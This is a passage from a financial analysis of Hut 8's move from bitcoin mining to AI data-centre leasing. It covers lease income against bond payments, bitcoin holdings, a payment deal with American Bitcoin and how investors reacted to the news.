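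Hut 8's profits are even less useful for judging the leases, because they rise and fall with the price of bitcoin. The company lost $177.1 million in the second quarter, mostly because its coins lost value. In the third quarter it earned $0.98 a share, when analysts had expected a loss of $0.72 (Griffin, 2026, *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results*). American Bitcoin alone earned $126 million that quarter (Basis Desk, 2026, *American Bitcoin Posts $126M Q3 Profit, Holds 8,427 BTC*). That is more than the whole group's revenue, so much of the profit must have come from a rise in the value of its coins.

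Hut 8's overheads have grown before rent from the lease has started. General and administrative expenses were $76.1 million in the second quarter, more than the company's revenue and up from $30.2 million a year earlier. Sean Glennan, the finance chief, said that $43.6 million of the increase was stock-based pay, which doesn't use cash but dilutes existing shareholders.

### What is left for shareholders after the debt payments

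The table shows what Phase 1 would leave for shareholders if the tenant pays full rent from December 2027 and Hut 8 repays the bond in equal installments from 2030. It uses the same figure for rent and NOI, as Hut 8 does.

| Lease year | NOI ($ million) | Payments to lenders ($ million) | Left over ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 527 | 260 | 267 |
| 2 | 543 | 260 | 283 |
| 3 | 559 | 479 | 80 |
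| 10 | 687 | 479 | 208 |
| 15 | 797 | 479 | 318 |
| All 15 years | 9,800 | 6,750 | 3,050 |

On average, about $200 million a year is left, less than a third of the NOI. Hut 8 still has to pay income tax and head-office costs out of that. If the debt payments instead rose 3% a year with the rent, the total left over would be about $2.9 billion, but the third year would leave $150 million instead of $80 million.

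Under the equal schedule, Phase 1 alone would not cover Hut 8's overheads in the third year. Even without the $43.6 million of extra share-based pay, expenses would total about $130 million over a full year at the second quarter's rate. River Bend and the December project should be contributing by then, so the shortfall is unlikely to cause a cash crisis.

Discounted at 10% to allow for the shareholders' greater risk, the $3.05 billion is worth about $1.5 billion when the lease starts. This is what the base term of Phase 1 is worth to Hut 8's shareholders before subtracting tax, overheads and any of Hut 8's own money that the project needs.

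They will also own a building free of debt at the end of 2042. If the tenant renewed for five years and the rent kept rising 3% a year, those years would bring in about $4.4 billion, more than everything left over from the first fifteen. But because that money is so far off, it is worth only about $0.8 billion when the lease starts, discounted at 10% a year, even if the tenant is certain to renew and the building needs no refit.

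A second bond on the same terms would roughly double these figures for the whole campus, but Phase 2 still needs its financing.

### How much bitcoin is left

Hut 8 has moved its mining into another company, American Bitcoin, but is still exposed to bitcoin because it controls that company and includes its revenue in its own accounts. American Bitcoin held 8,427 coins at the end of the third quarter, 425 more than three months earlier, Basis Desk reports. They were worth about $675 million at the early November price of roughly $80,000 each. A $10,000 move in the price would change their value by $84 million, more than the group's revenue for a quarter.

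Hut 8 also owns bitcoin directly. *Hut 8 Corp. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that the group held 13,696 coins in the autumn of 2025, including 3,418 at American Bitcoin, which left 10,278 with Hut 8. Some of Hut 8's coins secure a $200 million loan from FalconX, a digital asset firm. That loan replaced one from Coinbase and reduced the interest rate from 9% to 7%. Hut 8 can sell its other coins to pay for Phase 2, but they will raise less if bitcoin's price falls.

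The largest change to the mining business is the new agreement with American Bitcoin, which Hut 8 disclosed on December 1 in a Form 8-K, the filing US companies use for major news. CP24's *American Bitcoin shares jump on US$460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal* (2026) reports that American Bitcoin will give up its rights to space at certain Hut 8 sites but keep its machines. The agreement also ends the two companies' exclusive arrangement, so American Bitcoin can move machines to places with cheaper power.

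secwatch.observer lists the payments to American Bitcoin:

- $25 million upfront
- $25 million for removing machines
- up to about $410.7 million in monthly payments over 36 months

Hut 8 has given American Bitcoin notice to remove about 200 MW of mining machines. The AI lease signed at the same time uses about 200 MW of already-connected power, so the new tenant is very probably taking over the power that those machines now use. If so, this will be the first time Hut 8 has converted a mining site to AI, because River Bend and Beacon Point both started as undeveloped land.

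The maximum payment looks too large for 200 MW alone. At the second-quarter rate, 200 MW would earn a gross profit of about $55 million a year, so the $460 million maximum equals more than eight years of gross profit, and American Bitcoin would still keep its machines. The maximum may therefore also cover other sites that Hut 8 wants back later.

If Hut 8 owes the full amount, the monthly payments would average $11.4 million, or $137 million a year. The yearly total is more than half of the $234 million the company had free to spend at the end of June. Until the December project earns rent, the payments could leave less cash for Phase 2 of Beacon Point, unless Hut 8 can include them in that project's financing.

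Paying American Bitcoin $460 million would cost Hut 8's shareholders less than that, because Hut 8 owns most of American Bitcoin. If it owned 70%, for example, about $138 million would go to outside shareholders. But Hut 8 would still have to find the cash, and it could not use the money to pay its builders unless American Bitcoin distributed it.

### Why did the contracted total rise by more than $7.2 billion?

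Hut 8's base-term total rose from $26.6 billion in July to $35.4 billion in December, $1.6 billion more than the new lease accounts for.

Hut 8 said the December lease raised the total by 26%, which means that it stood at about $28.2 billion just before. The extra $1.6 billion was therefore part of the earlier leases by then. The other totals help to show what changed:

| | July | Just before the December lease (calculated) | After it |
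|---|---|---|---|
| Base-term contract value | $26.6 billion | $28.2 billion | $35.4 billion |
| Average yearly NOI | About $1.8 billion | About $1.8 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Utility capacity | 1,330 MW | 1,330 MW | 1,530 MW |
| Contract value with all renewals | About $68 billion | About $68 billion | $89.1 billion |

Only the base-term value changed between July and the December lease. The simplest explanation is that a tenant committed to years that were previously optional. A new lease or an expansion would have raised the capacity, and a higher rent would have raised the total value including renewals.

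In whole years, the amount fits Beacon Point best. One more year on both leases would add $1.64 billion, while two more years at River Bend would add about $1.2 billion and three would add about $1.8 billion. This is an inference from rounded totals, and Hut 8 could settle it by publishing the current length of each lease.

An extra year on the Beacon Point lease would matter most to the lenders, because the tenant would still owe rent when the last bond payment came due. Lenders considering Phase 2 would welcome the same protection.

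### How investors have reacted

Hut 8's shares have risen on news of leases and fallen on quarterly results:

| Date in 2026 | Share price | News |
|---|---|---|
| May 6 | Up about a third | First Beacon Point lease |
| July | Up 14% | Second Beacon Point lease |
| November 4 | Down as much as 22% | Third-quarter results, with revenue below forecasts |
| December 1 | Up more than 12% in early trading | $7.2 billion lease |

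The November drop was large for such a small revenue miss. Hut 8's revenue was $4.7 million below the $75.8 million analysts had expected, a shortfall equal to less than three days of average NOI from one Beacon Point lease. Investors may have cared more that Hut 8 had no completed Phase 2 bond to announce. The shares had also fallen 11% on the day of the 2025 third-quarter results, although revenue had nearly doubled.

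American Bitcoin's shares also rose on December 1, by nearly 8% before the market opened. Both companies could gain from the agreement if the power is worth more to an AI tenant than to a miner, because Hut 8 can then pay American Bitcoin to leave and still be better off.

Investors who favor Hut 8 argue that it can repeat what it did at Beacon Point. It signed three 15-year AI leases in about nine months and raised $7.5 billion for construction without recourse to the parent company. Genoot says Hut 8 is pursuing another 8.7 gigawatts of possible sites. Many will probably never be built, but some of the power that American Bitcoin uses could go to AI tenants sooner. Once the 200 MW of machines are gone, about 500 MW will be left, as much as one phase of Beacon Point. At Beacon Point's rent, that could bring in another $655 million a year, if AI tenants want the sites and Hut 8 can pay for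 the buildings.

The case against Hut 8 starts with the missing revenue, which Insider Monkey raises in the title of *Hut 8 (HUT) Has $26.6B in Leases, but Where Is the Revenue?* Eidelman told Genoot in August that the concern he heard most from investors was execution, because Hut 8 had never delivered projects of this size, on this timetable, for customers of this quality.

Shareholders also face dilution, although Hut 8 has said it doesn't expect to issue shares for its projects. In May, the investment firm Coatue converted a $159.3 million loan to Hut 8 into 9.7 million shares, which removed the last debt for which the parent itself was liable. In late 2025, Hut 8 had opened a program to sell up to $1 billion of new shares at market prices. If Phase 2 or the payments to American Bitcoin need more cash than expected, Hut 8 could easily raise it by selling shares after a rise like December's.

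The case for Hut 8 is stronger than its current accounts suggest, but much of it depends on work the company has yet to finish. The first real evidence should come from River Bend, where Hut 8 plans to hand over the building's data halls during 2027. Genoot said in August that crews there had started putting up structural steel in June and would finish the foundations by the end of August.
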